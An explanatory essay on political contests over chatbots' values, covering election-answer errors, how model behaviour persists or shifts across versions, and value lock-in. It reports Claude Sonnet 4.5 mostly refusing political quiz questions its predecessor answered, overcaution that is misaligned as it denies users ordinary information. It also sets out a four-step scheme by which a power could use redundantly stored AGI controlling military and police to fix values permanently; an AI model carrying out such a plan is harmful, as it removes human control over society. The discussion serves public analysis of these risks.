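People would still argue about facts under any of these settlements. A conservative and a liberal chatbot should give the same date for an election. But when researchers at Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). A party can demand that such an error be corrected without wanting control over the chatbot's values, though it may be quicker to notice errors that hurt its own side.

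Refusals are harder to divide between camps. A developer that lets users choose a viewpoint still has to decide which viewpoints to exclude, such as racial hatred, and which requests to refuse regardless of the user's politics. Two camps can each have a chatbot that gives their own answer about taxes, but if one camp's chatbot will help people build a weapon, the other camp is at risk too.

Most people also use the same few products. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Even an excellent conservative chatbot could leave nearly everybody using these defaults. A party that wants votes would then have almost as much to gain as before from controlling the values they express.

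### Why a victory may be short

A party that got the defaults it wanted would have to win them again with each new model. In Brookings's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered political quiz questions and added context, but its successor, Sonnet 4.5, mostly refused. The default changed because Anthropic released a new version, not because of a new law. OpenAI writes its guidelines to apply only up to three months ahead, according to *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI.

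Government rules haven't lasted much longer. Colorado repealed its law, GSA rewrote its clause, and the White House budget office's memorandum has an expiry date.

Alignment training, which aims to give a model the values its developer wants, can also fail to carry over to new situations. It "often generalizes poorly", Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. The team's attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In earlier experiments, Anthropic trained models to behave well in ethical dilemmas resembling one of its tests, and the models improved on that test but not on separate audits. A party that got a company to change a model's answers about immigration might likewise find the old lean in its answers about schools or housing.

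But some methods have broader effects. In the same experiments, training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably improved conduct in very different situations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if they had first been trained on documents discussing different written principles. So control over the written principles may be worth more than control over a list of approved answers. Most of this research concerned misbehaviour by AI agents, though, and political opinions may respond differently.

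### Why some of it may last

A model's habits can persist in later models, and Forethought describes several ways this could happen. Developers train new models partly on text that older ones wrote, and experiments have found that a model can pass on an attitude this way even after researchers filter out the text that expresses it. Liu and colleagues found something similar with political preferences. The Decoder suggests that Grok may lean left partly because xAI trained it on other chatbots' outputs. If so, Musk's competitors have had a lasting influence on his chatbot without intending to.

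People also get used to how a chatbot behaves. OpenAI found it hard to withdraw GPT-4o because users were attached to its manner, and businesses build software that relies on a model refusing certain requests. A company that changes its model's written principles has to get many teams to agree again and risks introducing faults that nobody has tested for.

Forethought expects developers to have little trouble changing a behaviour that is narrow and easy to notice, because they can write training examples against it. A chatbot's answer about abortion is one such behaviour. Broad attitudes, such as how far a model defers to its maker, would be harder to change.

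Precedents could last longest. If people come to expect chatbots to be impartial about the president and their own makers, a government that demands loyalty will visibly break a norm, and voters or customers may punish it. The same demand may pass unnoticed if people get used to chatbots that follow their owner's politics. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic could set a precedent about who may limit the military's use of AI, and court decisions usually outlast the models they concern.

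### Early rounds of a larger contest

The researchers MacAskill and Davidson think the stakes go far beyond elections. They expect AI systems to advise political leaders, draft laws and run organizations, perhaps including armies. A system's character, meaning its stable dispositions, would then affect whether it helps with a coup or reports one. They compare today's AI companies to an employer who chooses humanity's entire future workforce.

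The largest prize would be the power to fix a set of values permanently. *AGI and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can, would make extreme forms of this technically feasible. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how a dominant power could do it.

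1. It trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI power to enforce the constitution, for instance by making every military and police system obey it.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single attack can destroy it.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions haven't drifted.

Control of AI's values would then be a prize only one side could hold, since only one constitution could govern. But sharing would still be possible, at least in principle. MacAskill adds that two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty, if each could verify what the other's systems would do.

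For a dispute over a chatbot in 2026 to matter on that scale, its outcome would have to carry over into much more capable systems, and those systems would need real influence over what people do. MacAskill and Davidson take seriously the objections that companies will lose to competitors if they stray too far from what customers want, and that users can often override a model's character with instructions or retraining. But they argue that these pressures leave companies plenty of room to choose a model's character, since Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ and still attract users. Market pressure also can't shape how an AI behaves in a constitutional crisis, because such crises are so rare.

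The economist Robin Hanson doubts the last stage. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to MacAskill's earlier work on Overcoming Bias, he argues that lock-in would require someone to keep their own values stable and impose them everywhere, forever. The only scenario he thinks might achieve this is a single AI suddenly outgrowing all its rivals, which he considers unlikely. His objection is strong against permanent lock-in but weaker against a government using loyal AI to stay in power for fifty years, which would still be bad.

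### Old media politics in a new medium

A more ordinary explanation is that parties treat chatbots as they have long treated newspapers and television. The Media Research Center, a conservative group that spent decades accusing American broadcasters of liberal bias, now studies chatbots. Fox News reported critics' complaints that chatbots rely on left-wing media and silence opposing views. People can make that complaint without having any theory of advanced AI. India's and Turkey's governments also applied speech laws that predate chatbots.

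This explanation accounts for most of the public quarrels with fewer assumptions. But it is about motives, so it doesn't refute the argument about larger stakes, which is about consequences. A politician who only wants a headline could still help set a precedent that later governments use with far more powerful systems.

The two accounts do predict different behaviour.

| What to watch | If parties are fighting over future AI | If this is media politics |
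|---|---|---|
| Which systems they target | Also models inside armies, ministries and AI laboratories | Mainly the chatbots voters use |
| What they ask for | A say over whom the AI obeys and when it refuses | Kinder answers about leaders, parties and news sources |
| Where they want changes | Training and written principles, with outside checks | Prompts, cited sources and public apologies |
| How they respond to a clear label | They keep fighting | Many of them lose interest |
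| When they act | In all years, including when their own side governs | Mostly before elections and after embarrassing screenshots |

Interest in military AI alone wouldn't settle the question, because any defence ministry wants reliable control of its equipment. Stronger evidence would be a party trying to decide whom a civilian model obeys, accepting a worse model as a result, and supporting rules that would also bind its own side after it lost office. A party that wanted only better coverage would have little reason to do any of that.
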